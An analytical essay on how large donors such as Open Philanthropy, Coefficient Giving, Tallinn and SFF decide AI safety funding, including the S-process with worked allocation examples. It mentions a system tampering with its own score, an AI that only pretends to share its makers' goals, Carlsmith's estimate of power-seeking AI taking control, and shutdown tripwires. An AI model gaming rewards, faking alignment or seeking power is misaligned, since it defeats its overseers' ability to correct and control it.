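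The finances here are the hardest to follow in this part of the field. Macroscopic does not file the American tax returns that list other foundations' grants. Manifund's profile of Macroscopic lists its founders and the range of its grants, from $100,000 to $15 million, but not whose fortune it spends. Macroscopic does not seek donations and finds most of its recipients itself, so few outsiders see what it considers or turns down. SFF's 2026 grant to the Center on Long-Term Risk is public, but the share of the centre's budget that comes from Macroscopic is not readily available. That share cannot be inferred from Macroscopic's $30 million for 2025, because its interests in AI also include misuse and the welfare of AI systems, and the only AI programme it names is for governance.

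## The reasons large donors gave, and how those reasons changed

Macroscopic publishes little about why it gives. Open Philanthropy has published a great deal, including long essays by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it and left in April 2024. These publications show how it moved from scepticism about AI safety to committing about a billion dollars a year. However, nearly all of them were written by advisers rather than by Moskovitz and Tuna, who supplied the money.

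### The case against the Singularity Institute

In 2007, Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them. In a GiveWell (2010) post, he saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI, but did not think the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was a good use of a donor's money.

Two years later, Karnofsky set out the institute's argument as he understood it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build a machine far more intelligent than people. It will pursue some goal as fully as it can, and nobody will be able to stop it. Most goals would be disastrous for humans, so researchers must first work out how to give a machine a "Friendly" goal, one in harmony with what humans want.

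He began his reply by supposing that the institute had succeeded, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that a machine was Friendly. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the machine were switched on. The proof might use a wrong definition of safety, or the machine might have a flawed picture of the world, and nobody could have tested the theory by experiment.

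He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it has no goal of its own and no reason to trick the driver. He called such software a tool, as opposed to an agent, which acts on its own calculations. An advanced AI might work out the best action, explain its reasoning and leave the decision to people. He thought the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by assuming that an advanced AI would have to be an agent.

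Finally, he thought the story depended on too many guesses, because specialised programs might change the world so much in the meantime that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless or unimportant.

Karnofsky also had doubts about the institute itself. A thief had taken $118,803 from it in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, and few people with relevant expertise endorsed its arguments. He suspected that Thiel supported it because of the Singularity Summit or a general enthusiasm for ambitious technology, which fits what Thiel later said. Many supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected this argument and pointed out that the institute's leading figures did too. But he considered reducing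 existential risk a promising cause, and suggested that donors who agreed save their money for better organisations.

### What changed his mind

By 2016 he was an advocate. His explanation, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives most weight to a mistake about experts. He had assumed that any subject so important would have a community of qualified people, and that their silence meant they had strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he began to suspect that most of them had never looked into the matter, or feared that discussing it would make them seem unserious.

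Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication, thought its message much like MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem, and the published criticisms seemed weak. None used the distinction between tools and agents, which Karnofsky had guessed was why experts were silent. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that there were no strong counterarguments. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and now thought that agents might be easier to build than tools.

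He wrote this account after Open Philanthropy began funding the field, but earlier documents support it. In 2012 he said that clear endorsements would shift his views somewhat. In June 2014, shortly before *Superintelligence* came out, he wrote that his best guess was that people were neglecting a problem they could usefully work on. So he was already leaning towards the cause, and the book's reception probably mattered a little less than he remembered.

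In this case researchers influenced a donor, partly through work that earlier, much less wealthy donors had funded. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at FHI, which James Martin's gift had started. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found, organised the conference, and *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* credits the institute with partly winning over Karnofsky, the richer donor's adviser. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) calls his own conversion "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to take up AI.

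When Karnofsky lists his reasons for changing his mind about AI, he does not answer his own objection that nobody should trust an untested proof. That doubt is consistent with Open Philanthropy's later funding, since it accepted much of MIRI's warning but put most of its money into a different kind of research. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016) lists technical problems that looked worth working on, most of which concerned systems that researchers could already build and test. One problem was that a system meant to win a game might learn to tamper with its own score. The entry closest to MIRI's programme was a better theoretical understanding of what powerful systems should be like.

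### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chooses causes by asking how much is at stake, how little others are doing, and whether more money would help. Karnofsky's May 2016 case for funding AI safety addresses these questions in the same order.

On importance, Karnofsky relied on "transformative AI", a concept his organisation had defined for its own use. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes it as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, and thought a figure of 1 per cent or more was less debatable. Both figures are higher than the tiny probability he had refused to act on in 2012. His case also did not depend on Bostrom's argument about the enormous number of future lives.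 In *Conversation on existential risk*, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed whether to concentrate on extinction. Karnofsky preferred to think about global catastrophes in general, and doubted that there was a sharp line between these and extinction.

The work seemed neglected because few AI researchers studied the risks and Musk, the largest earlier donor, had turned to OpenAI. Karnofsky's biggest reservation had been about tractability, because work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be futile. He now thought some problems were concrete enough to start on, and that paying people to work on them would build a field even if their first results proved useless.

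He expected lost jobs and greater inequality to come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others, so by these criteria Open Philanthropy would probably give them less priority than accidents and misuse. The criteria also led him to leave out regulation, which he thought would probably be unhelpful at that stage. He worried that people paid to discuss misuse would have an incentive to stir up alarm.

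To test his views, he asked 35 AI researchers his team did not know well to talk, and 25 agreed. Fewer of them were strong sceptics than he had expected. This supports his views modestly at best, because several prominent people he took to be sceptics declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not thought much about the question. Karnofsky himself listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

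### Grants that will probably fail

Karnofsky called his general approach "hits-based giving". Open Philanthropy explained it in 2016 with two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000, so its expected value is the same:

$$0.9\times 0 + 0.1\times 5000 = 500$$

If a donor makes ten risky grants, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, one will succeed on average, and that success makes up for the nine failures. But the chance that all ten fail is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, and it takes around 50 grants to bring the chance of total failure below 1 per cent. These figures assume that the grants succeed or fail independently. AI safety grants often share a premise, such as a view of how advanced AI will work, and if that premise is wrong, they may all fail together.

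The approach favours research that ordinary funders avoid. Open Philanthropy said it would not require strong evidence, defer to experts, or try very hard to avoid conflicts of interest and intellectual bubbles. Karnofsky disclosed that he lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and argued that asking them to stand aside would deprive him of some of his best advice. These principles make sense of the 2017 grant to MIRI, which most of Open Philanthropy's own advisers would have found hard to justify on the published papers.

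A funder that expects most grants to fail is hard to prove wrong. In late 2016 a member of the effective altruism community wrote *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, which proposed measuring the success rate and offered $1,500 to anyone who would do it. Ten years later, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* lists early support for David Baker's Nobel-winning work on protein design, for campaigns to build more housing, and for campaigns against cages for hens. None of these three is in AI safety. Coefficient Giving also lists disappointments, including pandemic legislation that never received most of its proposed funding, and warns that its staff's estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. If the risky grant's real chance of success were 5 per cent, it would be worth only half as much as the safe one.

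### Dividing money between worldviews

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy did not give everything to the best cause, even though expected value seems to imply that a donor should. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving.

His main example compares a charity that helps people with campaigns against caging hens. GiveWell thought its best charity could save a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns spared about 200 hens per dollar from cages. If this made two years of each hen's life 25 per cent better, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years. To someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a human one, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity. If a human year is worth 100 hen-years, they still do 100 times as much. If hens don't matter, the campaigns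 are worthless, and more research on the campaigns will not settle how much hens matter.

One of his arguments for dividing the money uses diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, that a unit of money does 1 unit of good under nine of them and $k$ under the best, and that giving ten times as much to any one does only twice as much good. A donor with ten units of money can spread them and achieve $k+9$, or concentrate them and achieve $2k$. With $k=5$, Karnofsky's own figure, spreading wins by 14 to 10. Concentrating is better only if

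$$2k > k+9, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k>9$$

People who accept Bostrom's argument about future lives would put $k$ far above nine for reducing existential risk. Karnofsky needed to believe that the main worldviews were roughly equally good, all things considered, and he said he did. He also offered an argument that does not require comparing them. If people with different values had to agree on a rule before knowing which of them would be rich, they might agree that the rich one should spend something on everybody's causes.

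Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objected that the method, if meant to approximate expected value, does so badly. A better approximation would estimate the relative value of projects in different areas and move money until the last dollar did equal good in each area. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* describes a very similar approach, with a single minimum standard of roughly one year of healthy life for every $50, but that page is mostly about global health. On the choice between worldviews, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now says the best argument for diversifying is that there may be no common scale for comparing them. It names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient has kept the practice while changing its main justification,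 which suggests that it is more committed to the practice than to any one argument for it.

This policy limited how much went to AI safety for years. In 2016 Karnofsky thought tens of millions of dollars a year for about a decade could probably fund the best work in a field like this one, and that returns would then fall steeply. A decade later Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI in a year. His estimate may have been right at the time, because there were few people to pay. Coefficient argued in October 2025 that advances in AI had since brought in many more qualified researchers and made more projects possible. It also admitted that it had been slow to see how much more useful technical safety work had become. Some of its staff now think the main shortage is of people who can choose grants, as *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains.

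### A funder that did its own macrostrategy

How to divide money between the present and the distant future is a question of macrostrategy, and Open Philanthropy hired people to study several others. In March 2017 it published a list of technical and philosophical questions that might affect its grants, written by Luke Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI to join it. Longer reports followed. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, a 2021 interview, Karnofsky explained that his colleagues were making very large decisions about money and talent on the hypothesis that this century could be the most important in history, and wanted to examine that hypothesis.

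Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated when transformative AI might arrive. She used the human brain and biological evolution as rough guides to how much computation training such a system would take, then asked when someone could afford that much. Her median was about 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 report estimated the speed of "takeoff". His median was about three years to get from AI that could do a fifth of the intellectual work in the economy to AI that could do all of it.

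Joseph Carlsmith's report of 2021, which Open Philanthropy lists among its staff's key writings on AI, estimated the risk that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070. He broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. People would be able to build capable, planning systems (65 per cent) and have strong reasons to (80). Safe ones would be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones (40). Some of the unsafe ones would seek power and do great damage (65), this would grow until humanity lost control for good (40), and the result would be an existential catastrophe (95). Multiplying these gives

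$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx 0.05$$

He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Laying out the steps lets a critic say which number is wrong, but the answer depends heavily on judgement, because raising only the two 40 per cent figures to 60 per cent would more than double it.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for six essays that might change its views on the probability of human-level AI by 2043 and on the danger if it came by 2070. One of the two top prizes went to Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, economists who argued that low interest rates showed financial markets did not expect human-level AI within 30 years. Another winner, David Wheaton, argued that there was less than a 1 per cent chance that training would by default produce an AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals. It is hard to tell whether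 the essays changed Open Philanthropy's grants, since its AI giving grew quickly afterwards and rapid progress in AI would have been reason enough for that.

Open Philanthropy also studied how donors had helped other fields grow. Its History of Philanthropy project looked at cases such as the contraceptive pill, whose early research Katharine McCormick funded almost alone. In 2017 Muehlhauser compared the early growth of fields including bioethics, geriatrics and cryonics, and concluded that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships and new research centres, often work. Karnofsky had already listed all three in May 2016 as likely AI grants. The reports on AI came even later, after the $30 million grant to OpenAI. Most of this research came after Open Philanthropy had made its decision, so it could refine or correct that decision but could not have been the reason for it.

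Open Philanthropy therefore produced macrostrategy research as well as funding it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written about takeoff and power-seeking long before, but its staff put numbers on these questions that others could dispute, and "transformative AI" became a common term in the field. This work gave Open Philanthropy influence that doesn't appear in lists of grants. Outside researchers applying for money could see which questions its staff cared about, and would know that the people reading their applications might have published their own answers. But the prizes, like GPI's papers, are evidence that it did not insist on agreement.

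### What Tallinn, Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences ask for

Tallinn wanted safety mechanisms for AI well before most large donors took an interest. In an exchange published by GiveWell, Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) discussed "tripwires", hidden devices that would shut down an AI if it began to behave abnormally. His current priorities, as Manifund summarises them, are more political. Besides the speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, he wants certificates for data centres, labels on AI products, and committees with the power to veto development. He would also like people to build things such as AI for healthcare, AI that assists human intelligence, and controls in the hardware that AI runs on.

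The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says its evaluators may depart from these priorities, but many of its grants match them. In 2026 Tallinn gave $1,017,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, and $297,000 to a healthcare AI project at Berkeley. SFF's parent company is also offering a prize of $5–20 million, with at least $5 million from Tallinn, for getting rival AI laboratories to inspect one another's security under independent supervision.

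Coefficient's requests for proposals are broader on research and more cautious about limits on AI development. An early 2025 call offered about $40 million for 21 areas of technical research, mostly experiments on language models. Its call on AI governance, described in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, covered technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law, and "strategic analysis and threat modeling". Karnofsky's early wariness of regulation had evidently faded. None of these headings mentions pausing AI development or limiting its speed, though researchers could have proposed to study either under several of them.

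The organisation took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, when it was trying to become more than the adviser of one couple. It now offers other donors 14 funds, so its reasoning can influence their giving too. Its tone has changed too. In 2016 Karnofsky praised slow, steady support for a growing field, but in September 2026 its president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote that transformative AI might arrive soon and that the world was not ready. She promised more money and faster decisions, and launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start new organisations. It offers from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for a large operation.

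Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* takes aviation, medicine and finance as models because they have bodies that investigate accidents, regulate trials and audit accounts. Coefficient's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists other gaps, such as policy work in neglected countries and better written specifications of how AI models should behave. Coefficient's staff say the gaps persist mainly because funders receive few promising applications. If so, some topics lack money because nobody credible has asked for it, and not only because of donors' preferences.

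Tailwind accepts only projects aimed at catastrophic risks. A separate call, announced in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), offers $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries, but excludes developing new AI tools for health. Neither therefore covers the AI healthcare technology that interests Tallinn.

Schmidt Sciences, the Schmidts' research foundation, has the narrowest programme of the three. Its 27 academic projects are mostly basic research on why AI systems behave unsafely and how to test them. Someone campaigning for speed limits on AI could find support from Tallinn but would have little to apply for at Schmidt Sciences. A university computer scientist who studies tests for language models could approach all three, and FAR.AI has received money from each. None of the three names decision theory as a priority,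 and the closest any of them comes to macrostrategy is Coefficient's heading for strategic analysis.

### Reasons written after the decision

Open Philanthropy warned readers not to expect its public pages to justify a grant fully. In 2016, its staff recommended grants in internal documents, and after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea, other employees "translated" the internal case into a public one. Karnofsky wanted this process so that nobody would avoid a good grant because it was hard to explain. This probably freed staff to take risks, but it means a grant page is a later summary that may leave out what mattered most. Since August 2017, the pages have also left out personal relationships between staff and the organisations they fund.

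Advisers' reasons can also differ from the donors'. Good Ventures withdrew from several subjects in 2024. In October 2025 Coefficient said that Good Ventures sometimes declined opportunities that its advisers considered outstanding, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. Coefficient told other donors that their money could typically do two to five times as much good as Good Ventures' next dollar in AI safety. That figure comes from an appeal for money, and part of the gap exists because policy groups benefit from having several independent funders. But if the figure is even roughly right, the preferences of Moskovitz and Tuna were keeping money from work that their advisers rated more highly than some of what they funded.

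In 2026 Moskovitz gave $785,000 through SFF to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and $480,000 to PauseAI Global. A reader of Coefficient's documents would not have predicted either grant. SFF's evaluators recommended both, so the grants may reflect the evaluators' reasons more than his.

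## How individual grants are chosen

Donors who give away tens of millions of dollars a year cannot read every proposal, so the large donors in this field leave most of the reading to others. These donors differ in who does the reading and how much they still decide themselves.

### Programme officers and small committees

Coefficient Giving employs programme officers, specialists who look for promising projects in one subject and write the case for each grant. Formally, these officers only advise. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, for example, records that the organisation "recommended" $4.5 million over two years for Lightcone Infrastructure, a Californian non-profit that runs the online forum LessWrong. Good Ventures can decline to pay, but the refusals that Coefficient has described mostly concerned whole subjects or kinds of recipient, so officers can probably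 choose grants fairly freely within an approved subject. Outside it, officers who expect a refusal have little reason to write the case, so even a complete list of declined grants would understate the donors' influence.

Donors have less say over individual grants when a small committee chooses them. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled gifts from many people and let a handful of managers spend them, so donors decided only whether to give. Even Tallinn gave on those terms, sending the fund $1.4 million through SFF in the second half of 2021. Between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, the fund paid out 327 grants totaling $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000, with a median response time of 29 days. It accepted half of the applications that passed a first screening. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about seven times the size of the fund's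 average grant.

This arrangement ended in 2026, when the managers decided to step back. *Closing the LTFF* explains that they closed the fund instead of handing it to successors because they believed donors had trusted them personally to spend the money as intended. That August, EA Funds launched a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, with a new full-time team. The new fund aims to back early-stage projects quickly and tolerate failures, because it expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive before enough organisations exist to use it.

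The new fund's scope is narrower than the old name suggested. It concentrates on technical safety and AI governance, and supports work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they involve AI. It will consider research on how a future with advanced AI might go well, which is close to macrostrategy, but expects this to be a small minority of its grants. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it relied on its 2023 evaluation of the old fund and has not yet evaluated the new one. Some of the former managers plan to keep choosing grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons.

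### Regrantors and public platforms

Manifund gives budgets to several individual regrantors and publishes their choices with their reasons. Joel Becker, for example, provided all of the $150,000 that Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, had raised on the site. He wrote that his opinion of the group was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues", as Manifund records. Four regrantors gave Lightcone Infrastructure $135,000 between them. (The FTX Future Fund used regrantors on a much larger scale before it collapsed.)

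The donor mainly decides whom to trust with a budget. Applicants whom the regrantors or their friends already know then have an advantage, since one person working alone has little time to investigate strangers. Organisations that regrant face the same limit. Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $12 million to pass on to academics and independent researchers, and FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* says the organisation can consider only people whom experts with a strong track record have nominated. A capable researcher without such a contact could not apply.

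Public platforms try to remove this barrier by letting anyone read and discuss applications. In 2026, one of them, grantmaking.ai, opened a $1 million round for work on existential risks from AI. A commenter on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* warned that reviewers might copy the first few comments or favour familiar names, and suggested collecting their first opinions privately. The organisers replied that they had considered hiding reviews from other reviewers but decided against it for this round. If later reviewers do follow the first, ten favourable comments may contain little more information than one. The round is also a very small part of what funders expected to give in 2026.

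### The S-process, step by step

SFF's S-process combines the judgements of several evaluators without requiring them to agree. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who once worked at MIRI, helped develop the process and set up SFF with Tallinn's support. SFF's first $2 million or so came from a charity that Critch had co-founded and Tallinn had funded.

An applicant to SFF usually needs a Speculation Grant before the evaluators will seriously consider the application. SFF gives a number of people, called speculation grantors, budgets for these quick grants, which pay for urgent work between rounds and also qualify applicants for the main round. Evaluators can admit an application without one, but Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote in a comment on *Lightcone Commons* that he would not feel comfortable calling these grants "optional in any meaningful way". Granted AI, a directory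 of grants, reports that over 95 per cent of the applications SFF evaluated had received one, so the speculation grantors decide much of what the evaluators see.

The evaluators then read, talk to one another and draw a curve for each applicant. The curve gives the value of the next dollar, which falls as the applicant receives more, since the first $100,000 might pay for a researcher and the last for a nicer office. Suppose an evaluator called Ana has $500,000 to divide between two applicants. She thinks A's first dollar is worth 1.0 and that the value falls in a straight line to zero at $600,000. For B it starts at 0.8 and reaches zero at $400,000. With $a$ and $b$ as the two grants in thousands of dollars, the values of the next dollar are

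$$v_A = 1-\frac{a}{600}, \qquad v_B = 0.8-\frac{b}{500}$$

If A's next dollar is worth more than B's, moving a dollar from B to A does more good by Ana's estimate. At the best division, moving a dollar either way would not help, so $v_A=v_B$. Together with $a+b=500$, this gives A about $327,000 and B about $173,000, and the next dollar to either is worth about 0.45. The software reaches the same division by allocating her money a little at a time, always to the applicant whose next dollar is worth more.

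Now add Ben, who prefers B. He thinks B's first dollar is worth 1.0 and A's only 0.5, and both of his curves reach zero at $500,000. With the whole budget, he would give B $333,000 and A $167,000. Suppose the donor gives each of them half of the $500,000 to allocate. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a rule in which participants take turns giving to whatever they value most at that point, taking account of what the others have already given. Under this rule, Ana puts every dollar into A and Ben puts every dollar into B, so each applicant receives $250,000. Ana would have given B $173,000 on her own, but now she gives it nothing because Ben is already paying for it.

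The donor also has to say how much to trust each evaluator. According to SFF, its funders do this with another set of curves, which give the value of letting each evaluator direct one more dollar. These weights can matter more than the evaluators' opinions. If the donor gives Ana $400,000 and Ben $100,000, Ben spends his $100,000 on B and Ana adds $73,000, which is exactly the result she would have chosen alone, so Ben's evaluation changes nothing. In this example, B receives the middle of three amounts: the $173,000 Ana would give it, the $333,000 Ben would give it, and Ben's share of the budget. Ben affects the result only when he controls more than $173,000.

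Taking turns favours projects that one evaluator loves over projects that everybody mildly likes. If Ben also thought highly of a third applicant whom Ana considered worthless, he could fund them from his own share, whereas a committee that averaged their scores might well reject the application. An unusual theorist therefore has to convince only one of a dozen evaluators, which is probably easier than convincing a majority.

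The method also gives evaluators a reason to hide their real preferences. Ana could pretend to dislike a project she expects Ben to fund, and save her money for something only she wants. Mowshowitz, who has evaluated for SFF four times, thinks people can game the system somewhat, but only in ways the others would notice, and that SFF is unusually good at shutting out those who try.

The donor sees the final result and can change it. The donor also decides how far down the list to fund. After the 2025 round, SFF published additional recommendations from its evaluators that Tallinn had not funded, hoping others would fund them (Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025)).

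SFF's past totals suggest that the evaluators may also influence the size of the budget. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* compares the totals for eleven rounds from late 2019 to 2024 with the estimates published beforehand. No round fell short of its estimate, and most exceeded the top of the estimated range. In the first half of 2023, SFF expected to distribute $10 million and distributed $21 million. Tallinn may have raised his budget because the applications were better than he expected, or SFF may make cautious estimates.

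Some of SFF's money does not go through the S-process. Since 2024, an Initiative Committee has made grants without waiting for applications. According to Granted AI, its members are Tallinn, SFF's advisers and two to five anonymous voters, so the donor helps choose individual grants.

### Two donors, one set of evaluators

The 2026 Main Round had three tracks. The six evaluators on the main track expected to distribute $10–20 million. Two smaller tracks, freedom and fairness, each had three evaluators and an estimated $2–4 million. The freedom track is for work on preventing concentrations of power, and the fairness track is for work on how AI can help people who have little power. Tallinn's contribution of $34.10 million and Moskovitz's of $29.03 million would each have exceeded the three estimates' combined maximum of $28 million.

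Two donors in the same round could draw on the same evaluators and applications, which allows an unusual comparison. The table shows some of the results, in thousands of dollars, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list.

| Recipient | Tallinn | Of which matching pledge | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 671 | 493 | 3,011 |
| METR | 2,201 | 1,426 | 0 |
| PauseAI Global | 1,017 | 0 | 480 |
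| AI Futures Project | 1,305 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 826 | 274 | 0 |
| Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation | 190 | 189 | 1,168 |
| Dovetail | 19 | 0 | 1,000 |

Moskovitz paid 98 per cent of Dovetail's grant and none of METR's. He would have paid 46 per cent of each if the two men had shared every grant in proportion to their totals. Tallinn contributed to all of the roughly 115 grants and Moskovitz to about 70. It is more likely that Moskovitz trusted different evaluators or adjusted the results himself than that he avoided some groups because they could go to Coefficient, since he gave to FAR.AI and Epoch AI, which Coefficient also supports. Either way, the choice of donor made a large difference even though the evaluators were the same.

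About $9 million of Tallinn's total is in matching pledges, which SFF introduced in 2025. A recipient gets the money only if it raises more from outside, so the grant also depends on other donors' judgements. METR, for example, has to persuade other donors before it can collect most of its grant. Matching pledges favour organisations that already know other donors, and they are worth less to an obscure theorist than the same sum in cash.

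SFF also keeps some control after the evaluators have finished. It withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth even though evaluators had supported his mathematics for the second round in a row. He had received $258,000 through the S-process the year before.

Mowshowitz reports that more than 200 applications in the round remained after the first filter, and that SFF asks evaluators for about 30 hours of work. That allows about nine minutes per application, with no time for meetings or writing notes. He regularly works longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. He wrote that nobody could keep so many applications in mind and that "the process was clearly breaking down", though his overall opinion of it remained positive. He had evaluated many of the applicants before. In nine minutes, an evaluator can judge a familiar group by its record, but has to either largely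 trust a newcomer's application or pass over it.

### Lightcone Commons

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a new platform that opens a version of the S-process to any donor who gives at least $100,000 a year. The platform is to run four rounds a year, compared with SFF's one main round. Evaluators can focus on subjects they know, whereas SFF requires them to at least skim everything. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant, and evaluators can recommend groups that have not applied.

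Donors can back projects directly, follow one or more evaluators, or bring an evaluator of their own. Habryka estimates that choosing projects directly takes about 50 hours, choosing among unfamiliar evaluators takes about 10, and following an evaluator the donor already trusts takes two or three. Most rich people with jobs will probably pick one of the quicker options. Donors can see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money, and can leave at any time before the final allocation.

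The platform's cost-sharing rule would also change the example of Ana and Ben. When two participants want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, up to the amount that both want it to receive. Suppose again that Ana has $400,000 and Ben has $100,000. Ana wants B to receive $140,000, so she pays four fifths of that and Ben pays one fifth, $28,000. He spends his other $72,000 on B as well, which brings its total to $212,000. Under the turn-taking rule, he had no effect. If the software follows the cost-sharing rule exactly, it gives the less trusted evaluator more influence, because he no longer has to pay alone for things his colleague also wants.

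Habryka expected the first round to distribute about $20 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million on condition that others matched it, and Moskovitz about $5 million. The round grew to about $45 million, and Lightcone Commons has since announced that its grants are decided. Participants can refuse to fund a grant but can't veto one that another participant wants to make, so a case like Wentworth's should end differently there. However, Lightcone reserves the right to refuse a grant if the donor wants Lightcone's non-profit or company to handle the payment.

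Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money donors direct through them, and the platform charges another 3 per cent, with discounts for large donors. An evaluator who attracts $5 million would earn $100,000. The fee pays for careful work, for which SFF's evaluators have had too little time. It also rewards evaluators for being popular with donors. An evaluator whose recommendations please a rich donor will earn more than one who criticises the donor's favourite cause. Habryka hopes that open debate among the evaluators will help donors tell good judgement from salesmanship.

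### Whether delegation spreads influence

The evaluators clearly have some independence. SFF has supported legal rights for rivers, a group that wants people to have more children, and a great deal of work on AI. In 2026 it recommended $295,000 for the Institute for Family Studies and $46,000 for a history of a defunct version of Leverage Research, a group SFF had once funded. One donor probably wouldn't think of all of these alone. Habryka describes Tallinn's method as recruiting people he respects who see the world differently and giving them plenty of latitude.

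This latitude has limits, however. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, an appeal for applicants, Shapira (2026) wrote that what SFF pays for "all comes down to Jaan's philanthropic priorities". Shapira was one of the six main-track evaluators that year. Evaluators are free to depart from those priorities, but an evaluator chosen by a donor may already share them. Applicants who read Shapira's advice would also shape their proposals to match the priorities, which would influence the research before any evaluator saw it.

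Donors also help choose the evaluators. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, which announced a fast 2023 grant round funded mostly by Tallinn, says that the organisers and funders together chose about five evaluators. They looked for people with good general reasoning whose networks included applicants and their referees. There are good reasons to choose evaluators who know the applicants. Daniel Dewey needed about 100 hours to understand MIRI's agenda, and someone who has followed it for years can judge a new proposal much faster. An acquaintance may also know that an applicant rarely finishes projects, which an application form would not show.

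But the evaluators and grantees come from a small circle. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that round's twelve evaluators. Two of the six on the main track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, ran MIRI, and the round's recommendations included $593,000 for Sam Eisenstat's research programme, half of it payable through MIRI. Bourgon and Soares may have stood aside from that decision. Another main-track evaluator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been an administrator at FHI.

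Lightcone Commons' evaluators overlap even more with the people it funds. Of the seven Habryka named for its first round, at least six have received money through SFF or belong to an organisation that has, with Mowshowitz the only possible exception. Yudkowsky and Soares are at MIRI, Yafah Edelman is at Epoch AI, Caleb Parikh headed the Long-Term Future Fund, and Elizabeth Van Nostrand received a $25,000 grant in 2022. Habryka's own organisation was the largest recipient in SFF's 2026 Main Round, with $3.68 million. Research councils also ask past grant winners to review proposals, but they can usually find reviewers who have never met the applicant. That would be nearly impossible in agent foundations, where most of the people able to judge the work have worked together.

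SFF brings in new evaluators, such as Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist who runs his own grant programme and announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that he would evaluate in 2026. The fairness track in 2025 included academics such as Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on AI ethics. Mowshowitz had feared that handing out money would spoil his friendships and make people less honest with him, but he reports that this has not happened at SFF. That is encouraging, though an evaluator would find it hard to notice if applicants had become less honest.

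Delegation also covers only a small part of the money. SFF's Main Round and the first round of Lightcone Commons come to about $109 million, or 6 per cent of what funders expected to give in 2026. Programme officers at Coefficient influence far more money. In agent foundations, however, delegation covers most of the money, because the largest identifiable grants come through SFF, and a dozen evaluators may decide whether a theorist can continue. Delegation has moved that decision from donors to people who understand the mathematics better, many of whom belong to the same small community as the applicants.

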